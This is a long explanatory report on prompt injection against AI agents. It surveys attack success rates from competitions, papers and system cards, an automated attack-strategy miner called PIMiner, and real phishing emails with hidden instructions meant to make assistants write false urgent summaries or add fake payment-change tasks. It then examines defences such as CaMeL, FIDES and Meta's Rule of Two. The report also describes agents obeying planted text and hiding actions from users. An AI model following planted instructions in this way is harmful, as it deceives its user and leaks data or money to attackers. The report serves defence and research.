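A better attacker can raise the success rate even if the agent doesn't change. When the researchers replaced GPT-5 with the weaker GPT-5-mini as the model that writes TAP's attacks, the success rate of its general-purpose attacks on GPT-5 fell from 4.7% to 0.4%. An employer can't assume that last year's test result still holds, because attackers may have better models now. The writer models sometimes refused to help, and some produced text that warned the target it was under attack.

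Attacks developed on one model often fail on another. GCG texts that had worked on Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though one set reached 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attacker who can develop attacks only on a small public model may therefore fail against a leading commercial one.

PIMiner, published in August, partly avoids this problem by reusing attack strategies rather than finished texts. It keeps a written library of which strategies have worked and on which models. For each new case, one agent selects up to three relevant strategies, and another writes an attack and revises it after each failure. Another agent then updates the library and records what failed. The system ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and built its library by attacking four models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

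Wang, Yin and colleagues then tried the attack method on 30 AgentDojo cases. Within ten attempts, it succeeded in 86.7% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53.3% against GPT-5.1, although neither model had been attacked while the library was being built. It succeeded in 40% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been attacked at that stage. Against Claude Opus 4.5, it succeeded in one case out of 30, which is too few to estimate the success rate precisely.

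Querying the target models while building the library cost about $20, on top of a Claude subscription. That cost is unlikely to deter a criminal who wants a company's customer list. But PIMiner received feedback after each attempt on whether it had succeeded, while a stranger who emails Maria's agent may get no response.

### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition to attack agents, run by the security firm Gray Swan with a prize fund of $40,000. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. They didn't know which model they were attacking. AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute sponsored the competition, and some of their employees co-wrote the paper.

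In one of the 41 scenarios, a user asks an agent to check for urgent email, and a marketing message in the inbox contains the attacker's text. The attacker has to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid what it had done from the user. The rates therefore leave out many cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker but did not hide this from the user.

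| Setting | What the agent did | Scenarios | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Called functions for shopping, healthcare, finance, home devices and software development | 18 | 4.82% |
| Computer use | Worked on web pages through screenshots, mouse and keyboard | 8 | 3.13% |
| Coding | Ran commands and changed code in software projects | 15 | 2.51% |

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper says that every model except Opus 4.5 was most vulnerable in tool use, but its own figures show that attacks on Gemini succeeded more often in computer use (16.2% of attempts) than in tool use (8.9%).

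Participants had advantages that a criminal would usually lack. They could read the whole conversation before writing their text, knew which action they had to cause, and saw the agent's response at once. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind and warn against reading them as measures of security in real products. The models date from 2025, and all but three ran with extended reasoning switched off.

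Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, withstood 99.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but participants succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 had success rates between 44% and 81% on the other models, while those that had worked on the weakest models rarely worked on Opus 4.5.

A separate competition, LLMail-Inject, tested only an email assistant. Hashmi and colleagues used the data, released by Microsoft, to count how many attacks completed each required step. Of 461,640 planted emails, nearly all reached the model and about half got past the defences. Roughly 10% made the assistant call a tool, and 0.72% made it send the attacker's chosen content to the chosen address. A company that counted only that last group would miss thousands of cases in which the assistant acted on the planted text but got the details wrong.

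A detector trained on old attacks can perform poorly on new ones. Hashmi and colleagues used the same data to train a detector to recognise emails that would complete every step. They scored it with F1, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number, where 1 is perfect. The detector scored 0.167 on emails from the same mix it had trained on, and zero when it was trained on the competition's first phase and tested on the second.

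### What AI companies report

AI companies publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's are unusually detailed on prompt injection and also give figures for OpenAI's models. Schneier (2026) quotes results for Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan benchmark in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. For Opus 4.8, the previous version, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%.

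OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse on the same benchmark, with a rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts, hardly better than the 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5%, was the most resistant model from a company other than Anthropic. Anthropic has an interest in a comparison that it wins by such a margin, but Gray Swan supplied the test. Gray Swan also gives AI companies the competition attacks on their own models to help them improve, so a later model may do well partly because its developers have seen similar attacks.

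None of these figures covers OpenAI's GPT-6 models, which came later. The figures also describe models rather than products such as ChatGPT Work, where a check like Auto-review might stop an action after an attack has deceived the model.

Anthropic's results for browser use are even better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. This is strong evidence of improvement, but the headline goes too far. Zero failures in 129 would be consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of what browser agents encounter. The true rate could be higher, because the sample wasn't random and future attackers will have seen how this model behaves.

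Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two months later, and its *System Card* (2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. These rates don't apply to the two models Anthropic has released since, which are described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

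System cards from different months can be hard to compare. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to attack Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed in February 2026. A later VentureBeat article says that 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 in coding succeeded, or 2.09% with Anthropic's extra safeguards. The increase could be due to a weaker model, a stronger attacker or a harder test.

Published attack rates for a single model can vary widely. In November 2025, Gray Swan tested Opus 4.5 with attacks it considered very strong, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Anthropic also tested the model in a browser against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. The table lists these results with those from the competition and PIMiner.

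| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Successful attempts out of all attempts | 0.5% |
| Public competition | Scenarios in which any attempt succeeded | 35.1% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Success with one very strong attack | 4.7% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Success within 100 attempts | 63% |
| Anthropic's browser test, no extra safeguards | Successful attacks out of those the model encountered | 8.0% |
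| Anthropic's browser test, improved safeguards | Successful attacks out of those the model encountered | 1.4% |
| PIMiner on AgentDojo | Cases broken within ten attempts | 3.3% |

A salesperson could truthfully quote an attack rate of 0.5% and a critic could quote 63%, so a company comparing two products should ask who attacked each one, how many attempts they had, and whether the product's safeguards were on.

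### Coding and office work under the same attack

Most published attack rates for coding and office work come from different tests, so the gap between them could be due to the attackers rather than the type of work. For example, an automated tool attacked Opus 4.8 in coding, while professional human attackers tested it in the browser. The browser results were much worse, possibly because the human attackers were better than the tool, though VentureBeat attributes the gap to the settings.

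The competition allows a fairer comparison because the same group of people attacked both settings and the organisers counted successes per attempt under similar rules. Attacks succeeded nearly twice as often in tool use as in coding, at 4.82% against 2.51%. The published margins of error are only about ±0.1 percentage points, but they appear to be calculated as if each attempt were independent. A small number of skilled participants strongly influenced the results and chose where to spend their time, so the true uncertainty is larger.

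Some of the tool-use scenarios also involved home devices or software development rather than office work. The coding scenarios may have been easier for the models. Dziemian and colleagues built them from real records of coding agents and suggest that these resembled the models' safety training material. If so, the gap reflects how much training the models have had on each kind of work, and developers could narrow it with more realistic training on office tasks.

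Opus 4.6 was tested on coding and on operating a computer through its screen, with the same number of attempts in each setting. VentureBeat describes the attack as the same in both. Without extra safeguards, none of the 200 coding attempts succeeded. When the model used a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. With safeguards, the latter figure was 57.1%. Office agents also use screens, for instance when a program has no connector, but the screen test doesn't measure the risk to an agent that reads mail through Gmail's connector.

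That gap closed quickly, at least for single attempts. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, by hugobowne, reproduces Anthropic's figures for its next large model, Claude Mythos Preview. With extended reasoning on, attacks on computer use succeeded 0.43% of the time, about one-fortieth of the rate for Opus 4.6. In browser tests without safeguards, the rate fell from 80.41% to 0.68%. The evidence that office-style work is easier to attack than coding therefore comes mostly from models that Anthropic and others have already replaced.

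### Why small rates matter

An attacker who fails can often try again. By the LLRX formula for independent attempts, an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and more than a 99% chance in 500. Sending Maria 100 emails costs almost nothing, although her mail system might start to block them.

The table uses published results to show how far off the formula is for actual attempts. For each one-attempt rate, it lists the rate expected over a larger number of attempts if attempts were independent, alongside the rate testers observed.

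| Test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| PIMiner against Claude Sonnet 4.5, competition scenarios | 28.6% | 10 | 97% | 42.9% |

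The formula overestimates the risk every time, and usually by more as the number of attempts grows. This is probably because an average rate combines easy cases with nearly impossible ones. Suppose an agent does 100 kinds of task. An attack works 10% of the time on ten of them and never on the other 90, so the average rate is 1%. After 100 attempts on each task, the attacker will almost certainly have succeeded at least once on all ten vulnerable tasks and on none of the others. That is 10% of the tasks, while the formula predicts 63%.

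The agent is safe on 90 tasks, but on the other ten an attacker needs only about seven attempts for a better-than-even chance of success. If one of those ten is answering supplier emails, Maria's risk is much higher than the 1% average. Knowing which tasks are vulnerable would help her employer more than knowing the average.

One successful attempt can also make later ones more likely to succeed, because a person who finds a text that works can reuse it. In the competition, one group of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Successes against some models rose more steeply after several thousand attempts, perhaps because someone had found such a text.

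An attacker can send the same email to many companies. If 10,000 companies use the same agent and the email has a 0.2% chance of success at each, the expected number of successes is 20, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if all the agents run the same model and do similar work, the email may fail at nearly every company or succeed at many of them. A company that sells one agent to thousands of offices has to plan for many successes at once, even if attacks rarely succeed on average.

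### Attacks in use

Every attack rate so far comes from authorized tests. There is much less evidence about attacks by criminals. On 7 October 2026, the security firm Barracuda published its analysis of a phishing campaign whose emails also contained hidden instructions for AI assistants.

The sample Barracuda examined looked like ordinary internal mail, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The same mailbox appeared as both sender and recipient, and the message came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge a sender's reputation. It gave the human reader a password-protected attachment, which is harder for security software to check, along with the password. If the reader ignored the message, the hidden text could lead their assistant to describe it as genuine or urgent in its summary.

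This attack only requires the agent to write a misleading summary that the employee acts on, so it can work even if the agent can't send mail or open web addresses. Limits on outgoing data, such as OpenAI's Safe Url, would not prevent it. Restricting the agent to writing drafts would not prevent it either if Maria trusts the agent's account of what is urgent.

Barracuda also described an invoice email with a hidden instruction to add a false priority task to the assistant's summary. The task was to change a supplier's payment details, which could lead an employee to send money to the attacker. Another example was a CV with a hidden instruction for a screening tool to score the candidate 10 out of 10, similar to the case David C had imagined at the NCSC.

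These examples show that people are planting instructions in business documents. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and Infosecurity Magazine's report doesn't identify an assistant that followed the instructions or a company that lost money. In LLMail-Inject, nearly all the planted emails reached the model, but fewer than one in 100 achieved the attacker's aim, so an email that reaches a model won't necessarily work. The assistant tested had defences that a real office might lack, so its rate can't be applied to the campaign Barracuda described.

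Evidence that agents can be deceived comes mostly from researchers who attacked accounts they controlled, as Varonis did with Pinchy and Cato did with Copilot. These experiments show that an agent on the market would have followed a criminal's instructions at the time, but not that any criminal sent them.

Evidence of financial loss or stolen data would have to come from victims, or from vendors who can see what their agents did. Microsoft reported no such harm after EchoLeak, and Supabase reported none after the MCP demonstration, but both companies had an incentive to report none.

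A successful injection looks like an authorised request in an agent's logs, and a real loss could be hard to recognise for other reasons too. With an email like Barracuda's, the employee might have opened the attachment even without the assistant's advice. If someone at Maria's company changed a supplier's bank details because of a false task in a summary, the bank would see a payment that an employee had approved, and the police would probably record it as ordinary invoice fraud. To find the cause, an investigator would need the original email with its hidden text and a copy of the summary the employee read.

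## CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted text away from decisions

AgentDojo and similar tests measure how often a model follows instructions planted in the text it reads. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), limits what those instructions can do when a model follows them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls it the first credible defence he has seen that "doesn't just throw more AI at the problem".

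CaMeL builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in April 2023. The pattern divides an agent's work between a planner model, which decides what to do and never receives untrusted text, and a reader model, which processes untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL adds an interpreter, an ordinary program that records where each piece of data came from and checks a policy before every tool call.

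### One request, step by step

Suppose Maria tells her agent, "Send Bob the document he asked for in our last meeting. His email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes." The planner receives this request but not the notes, and writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python. In simplified form, it might look like this:

```
notes    = find_latest_meeting_notes()
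address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
name     = ask_reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The interpreter then runs the program line by line:

1. It fetches the notes and labels them with their source. Labels can also record who may read a piece of data.
2. It passes the notes to the reader, which returns Bob's address. The program can require an answer in a fixed format, in this case an email address.
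3. It gets the document's name in the same way, and labels both answers as derived from the notes.
4. It fetches the document with that name.
5. Before sending the email, it checks the labels against a policy. In Willison's example, the policy allows an email only if the recipient is trusted.

The planner never receives the notes, the address or the document. It only writes names such as `address` for values that the interpreter fills in later. This resembles the parameterised queries that prevent SQL injection, in which a program sets the command before untrusted text arrives. The reader can be a smaller model that runs on Maria's own computer, so the company that supplies the planner doesn't need to see her files.

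### When the notes name the wrong recipient

Suppose the notes are in a shared file, and an attacker adds an instruction to send Maria's contracts folder to the attacker. The reader may accept the instruction, but it can't open the folder or send anything. The planner never receives the instruction, and its program has no step that involves the contracts.

The attacker then tries a simpler attack, replacing Bob's address with their own. The program sends the document to whatever address the reader finds, so the dual-LLM pattern alone would not stop it from going to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw in Willison's original proposal.

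CaMeL's recipient policy stops the message. The address comes from a file that outsiders can edit, and Maria hasn't approved it, so the interpreter prompts her before sending. Like OpenAI's Safe Url, this check doesn't depend on recognising hostile wording. But the same prompt would appear for Bob's real address if that were new, so Maria still has to notice which address is wrong.

An attacker who works with Bob could instead leave his address unchanged and replace the document's name with that of a confidential redundancy plan. If Bob is a trusted recipient, the policy would let the email through. A second policy could check whether the recipient is allowed to read the file. If Bob is allowed to read both documents, the email would pass that check too, and he would receive the wrong one.

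### What the design guarantees

Debenedetti and colleagues claim "strong guarantees against unintended actions and data exfiltration". Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) write in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that the two-model split fixes which tools the agent can call, in what order and under what conditions. The split doesn't protect the values that go into those calls or the answers that decide between two branches of the program. CaMeL needs its labels and policies to protect those.

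Planted text therefore can't add a step to Maria's program or cause an action that a policy forbids. This holds only if the interpreter tracks every label correctly, the policies are right, and Maria's own request is trustworthy. The guarantee doesn't cover harm from an action that both the program and the policies allow.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that CaMeL doesn't always track labels correctly. In one case, a program sets a variable to mark a customer as rich, and changes it only if the customer's balance is low. CaMeL updates the variable's label only when the change happens. If the balance is high, the variable keeps its public label, and a later step can use it to send an email that reveals the balance is high. An attacker can't write the program, so they would need the planner to produce code like this by itself.

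Another fault could affect more ordinary work, such as writing emails. When a program inserts an untrusted value into a longer piece of fixed text, CaMeL treats that value as trusted. CaMeL also uses code outside the interpreter to retry failed programs, and Garby and colleagues show that repeated attempts could reveal a secret one bit at a time.

These are software faults, so engineers can fix them. Garby and colleagues built a competing system whose interpreter comes with computer-checked proofs. CaMeL has no comparable proof, and the paper that introduced it calls formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work.

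Proving such a system secure also requires a definition of a leak. If Maria tells her agent to send her free times to anyone who requests a meeting, a stranger can get them just by asking. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) therefore compares an agent with an otherwise identical one whose model never obeys untrusted text. Planted text causes a leak only if it reveals something that no input could have obtained from the second agent. By this definition, planted text that makes the agent send Maria's free times does not cause a leak, but planted text that makes it send a password reset code does.

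### How many tasks CaMeL completes

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policies on and off. The table shows the share of runs completed correctly without an attack, along with the results for their own system, Randori.

| System | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 37.5% |
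| Randori, policies on | 75.0% | 64.6% |

CaMeL used its two models both with and without the policies, so the drop comes from the policies rather than from replacing an ordinary agent with CaMeL. With so few tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more in each direction. But Garby and colleagues cite similar results from AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where CaMeL completed 7 of 21 and a related system, TypeGuard, dropped from 15 to 8 when its policies were on.

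With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but the policies cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. Only five attacks succeeded in 622 results with the policies off, partly because in about two-thirds of the pairs of tasks and attacks, the attack required a step that the planner would never have written for that task. The policies would matter more against an attacker who knew the design and concentrated on changing values, such as Bob's address.

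Many tasks fail because the agent has to use untrusted data for a sensitive action. If Tom asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the account number has to come from that file. In an office, CaMeL could ask Tom to approve the payment, so the 37.5% is closer to the share of tasks it can do unattended.

Randori completes some of this work without asking. Its planner writes the program before reading any outside data, and in doing so can mark a particular untrusted value as acceptable for a particular use. Removing this ability cut MiMo-v2.5's completion rate from 64.6% to 54.2%.

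Two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded, both in a task where the agent had to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the payment details. The CaMeL paper places this attack outside the threats the design covers. If a user tells an agent to pay whatever a file says, a record of the file's origin can't show that the amount is false.

The extra models and checks also make an agent slower and more expensive to run. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences against prompt injection and found that those that control an agent's actions could cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent. This figure is the maximum for that group, not a measurement of CaMeL. None of the eight combined strong security, high usefulness and low delay.

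The design is harder to use when a program has no connector and the agent has to click on a screen. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write every step in advance, including what to do if, for example, a cookie notice appeared. These plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for CaMeL's plans in AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use. It used no policies, because they are hard to apply to clicks when the same action might open a file or delete it.

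### Microsoft's FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a similar design from Microsoft researchers. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trustworthy and one for who may see it. Anything the agent derives from several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels.

CaMeL's planner writes a whole program before the work starts, while the FIDES planner chooses one step at a time. FIDES can hide untrusted results from its planner behind placeholders. If the planner needs information from a hidden email, it can query a second model that has no tools and can only answer in a restricted format, such as yes or no. The planner can also read the email directly, but then everything it does next counts as influenced by untrusted text, and the policies may forbid some actions.

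With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. When FIDES and a basic agent both had to obey policies, FIDES completed 8% more tasks with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. With policies off, it completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent because its extra machinery interfered with the work. These figures come from the system's developers, who tested it with older models.

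Developers can now try FIDES in their own agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced it in May as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, a software kit for building agents. By default, the main model sees only references to untrusted text, which requires extra calls to a second model.

Google has borrowed part of CaMeL for browsing in Chrome. A separate model called the User Alignment Critic examines proposed actions and can veto them. Google says that in the version for businesses, the critic receives only metadata about an action, which keeps it away from a hostile page's text. But Google acknowledges that Chrome's main planning model reads web pages and is "inherently vulnerable" to planted instructions. The critic is also a model making a judgement, so it doesn't provide CaMeL's guarantee about which actions can run.

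### "Deal with the requests in my inbox"

A request like this would save Maria time, but CaMeL's planner can't write a complete program for it. One sender might want a copy of an invoice, another a meeting and a third a correction to a contract, and the planner has to choose the steps before it has that information. Costa and colleagues call such jobs data dependent, and give the example of asking an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app.

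The planner could write a program that handles a few common types of request. The program would use the reader to classify each email as being about an invoice, a meeting or something else, then follow fixed steps for that type. An attacker could get an email misclassified, but couldn't make the agent do anything outside those steps. Foerster and colleagues call this kind of misdirection "branch steering". In their tests, a fake cookie notice could make an agent follow a link to an attacker's site, because the plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices. Maria would have to handle every request the program didn't cover.

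A more flexible program would let the reader model choose any tool for each email. This happened by accident in Garby and colleagues' rerun, when CaMeL had to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so the text of the file determined what the agent did, even though CaMeL still had two models. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policies off.

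FIDES could let its planner read Maria's email and then restrict what the planner does. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an agent that handles unanswered email for an employee called Alex. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has written out of curiosity. Once the agent has read both emails, it labels its reply as readable only by people who could read both, which leaves only Alex. The agent therefore can't send the reply to Marco without asking, though it could if Priya had copied him into her email.

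This would prevent a leak even if Marco meant no harm and the agent just made a mistake. But the label doesn't show whether the reply contains sales figures. If Marco had only asked about lunch, the agent would still have to ask Alex before replying, unless it handled the two emails separately. Separate sessions would remove many of these interruptions, but the agent would lose the information it needs when one email answers a question in another.

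A company could take away the send tool before the agent reads any mail. Dongol proves that removing every tool that planted text could trigger, no later than when the agent first reads untrusted text, prevents extra leaks under certain conditions, including that each planted instruction causes only one tool call. But the agent then couldn't answer anyone. Dongol notes that a system that refused every action would also count as secure, so a system's usefulness has to be tested separately.

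In *AgentSentry*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to keep more of that usefulness. Before an action, their system reruns the agent's last step with instructions removed from the outside text. If the agent no longer proposes the same action, the text probably caused it, so the system cleans the text and continues. No attack succeeded in their AgentDojo tests, and the agents completed 76.1% of tasks on average while under attack, but a new attack could still get through. The system may also suit Maria's inbox poorly, because she wants emails to cause actions and a genuine request could look much like an attack.

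Maria could also read a list of the requests herself and tell the agent which ones to carry out. Each would then be an instruction from her, and CaMeL could plan it like the request about Bob. The agent would still find the invoices and write the replies, but Maria would have to decide what to do.

### False summaries and the work of writing policies

CaMeL controls the agent's actions, so it wouldn't stop a false summary like the one Barracuda's invoice email was meant to produce. The interpreter can record that a claim came from a stranger, but this helps only if the product shows Maria the source and she checks it.

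Someone also has to decide which recipients, files and actions are acceptable. The CaMeL paper says that "prompt injection attacks are not fully solved." It says that users have to write and maintain policies, and that too many approval requests will tire them. Willison, who has worked on web security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies. He hopes for good default settings and a clear interface.

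Microsoft's prototype shows how much work this involves. To add a connector, a developer has to describe the format of each tool's results, write code that passes on the labels, and write or choose a policy. The sample policy for posting to a Teams channel allows a message if no untrusted text could have influenced the request. Otherwise, it checks whether all the channel's members are allowed to read the message and, if any aren't, requires the user's approval before posting it.

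Agent Framework treats a data source as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. An employer could therefore install FIDES, forget to label a customer form, and leave the agent open to attacks like ForcedLeak. Microsoft has asked for views on a stricter default.

The wording of an approval also matters. Suppose Maria approves a reply, and the system takes this as permission to send one email. Dongol shows that planted text could make the agent use that permission to send private data, and the system would then block Maria's real reply. If she approves the exact text instead, the agent can't send anything else. Even then, an attacker who measures when the reply arrives may learn whether a secret matches the approved text exactly, though this would reveal little in most offices.

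Researchers who favour strict designs accept that their agents will be less useful. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations. They write that their designs place limits on agents that "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks", and they consider this a valuable trade-off.

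### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler restriction that needs no labels or special interpreter. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. The rule is based partly on Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers changes such as deleting a file or altering a record. The table applies the rule to common office tasks.

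| Task | Possible without approval | Needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Triage mail | Summarise messages and suggest replies | Reply to strangers, or move and delete messages |
| Answer customers | Answer general questions with no access to accounts | Use private records in a reply, or issue a refund |
| Query a database | Answer an employee's question | Change data after reading text that customers wrote |
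| Update records | Make changes based only on trusted staff entries | Turn emails or web enquiries into changes |
| Prepare reports | Research public sources, or show the user a report based on private data | Publish a report that combines private data with outsiders' text |
| Schedule meetings | Suggest times to the user | Accept an outsider's invitation after checking a private calendar |

"Deal with the requests in my inbox" needs all three properties, so Maria would have to approve the results. The rule is also cruder than CaMeL because it applies to a whole session. If Maria asks for a summary of her mail and then asks the agent to rename her contract files by date, the rule requires approval for the renaming. CaMeL could rename the files without approval because strangers' emails can't affect that part of the program.

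Meta does allow an agent that reads untrusted email to write to trusted recipients without approval. This would help Maria answer colleagues, but it might have let through the resignation letter in OpenAI's demonstration, since most companies would trust their own chief executive's address. Meta warns that its rule doesn't prevent false answers or ordinary mistakes.

An agent can also change which two properties it has during a session. In Meta's example, it first uses the internet without private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Dongol's proofs suggest this is safe only if the agent's memory contains nothing private when it reads untrusted text. Otherwise, the text can make the agent send private data out while it can still communicate. An agent that remembers earlier conversations may therefore need to start in a fresh session.

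Meta concedes that its rule works poorly for background tasks because a person may not be there to approve actions. It is researching whether other AI systems could approve them instead, which would again leave the decision to a model.

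## Why office agents are harder to secure than coding agents

Under Meta's rule, many of an office agent's most useful actions have to wait for a person's approval. Programmers approve their agents' actions too, but they usually have other protections if they approve the wrong one. They can test the result, go back to an earlier version, or have the agent work on a copy of the software that no customers use. Office workers can do less of this, so their employers can be less confident that an agent will stay secure under attack.

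The table compares a typical coding task with a typical office task. Some coding tasks lack the advantages in the middle column, and some office tasks have them.

| Question | Fixing a fault in a program | Handling a supplier's email |
|---|---|---|
| Can a program test the result? | Often | Rarely |
| Can someone undo the action? | Usually, until the change goes live | Not after the reply has gone |
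| Can the agent work on an isolated copy? | Usually | Only for part of the job |
| Who can write what the agent reads? | Mostly colleagues, but also authors of packages and web pages | Anyone who knows the address |
| Does the task require sending data out? | Seldom | Usually |
| Does the data contain genuine instructions? | Sometimes | Most of the time |
| Can the user judge what they approve? | Sometimes | Often only with facts from elsewhere |

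### Testing, undoing and copying

If a programmer asks an agent to correct how a shop's website calculates tax, automated tests can check the calculations in seconds. A wrong result fails the test whether a planted instruction or an ordinary mistake caused it. No such test exists for a reply to a supplier. When Pinchy sent the customer export to the false "Dan", it answered the question and attached the right file. AgentDojo can score office tasks automatically only because it defines the correct outcome of each task in advance, which nobody does for a real inbox.

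Tests find only the faults that programmers thought to look for. An agent could follow a planted instruction to add a hidden way into the website, and the tax tests would still pass. So someone also has to read the changes, and programmers have good tools for this. Version control software, usually Git, stores earlier states of a project and shows which lines have changed. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners who use agents, and 73.9% said they review the agent's changes manually.

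Version control also lets people discard bad changes. Anthropic relies on this in Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, edits inside the project folder skip the classifier because the user can review them through version control. Office programs often keep earlier versions of documents too, but no program could have retrieved the customer list after Pinchy sent it.

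A programmer can also give an agent a copy of the project with invented customer records, then check the finished change before it reaches the real system. In the same survey, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. Supabase recommends this separation too, but support staff like Tom need the real records. Working on a copy also doesn't protect confidential information. If Maria's agent uses a duplicate of her contracts folder, it can't damage the originals, but it can still reveal the prices in them.

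### Strangers' text and outgoing messages

Employees write most of a company's own code, and they need an account to change it. Coding agents also read outside packages and web pages, but the company can restrict which ones. Office agents may read a mailbox, which accepts text from anyone who has the address, and the ForcedLeak attack required only a public sales form.

An employer can also limit an office agent's access. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body for AI developers, suggests letting an email agent process only messages from trusted senders, see only part of the inbox, or write only to approved recipients. These limits would suit an agent that arranges meetings between colleagues, but a sales team would lose customers if its agent ignored strangers.

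A coding agent can do much of its work with the network blocked, as it is by default in Claude Code's sandbox, but an office agent often has to send something to finish the job. Straiker, which sells security for AI agents, writes in *The Enterprise's Quiet Failure Mode* that "every legitimate action is also an outbound channel." Email played a part in 68.8% of the successful attacks on office agents in Straiker's tests, both to deliver instructions and to carry data out, though that share depends on which connectors Straiker chose to test. An employer can't simply block outgoing messages, and in Copilot Cowork, even messages to the user's own account leaked files.

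Coding agents and office agents both find genuine instructions in what they read. A coding agent may have to follow a README, the file that explains how to install and run a project, but it can finish many tasks while ignoring every request that didn't come from the programmer. An office agent that handles its user's email can't do this, because its job is to act on requests the user hasn't read.

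### Two emails that differ by one clause

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that separating instructions from data is therefore the wrong aim for many of these tasks. The paper starts from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges the sharing of information by the norms of the situation. A doctor may send test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. The judgment depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is and under what authority it is shared. The paper applies the same five questions to an agent's actions. On this view, a prompt injection succeeds by supplying a false answer to one of them, such as an approval that nobody gave.

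Researchers tested current defences on 4,200 generated pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause. In one, the sender claimed that the recipient's email assistant already had authority to reply, while in the other, the sender said only that an automatic reply would be fine. Two of Meta's classifiers for detecting injections scored 0.43 and 0.59 at distinguishing the two kinds of email, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The emails contained none of the usual attack phrases, so there was little for the classifiers to detect.

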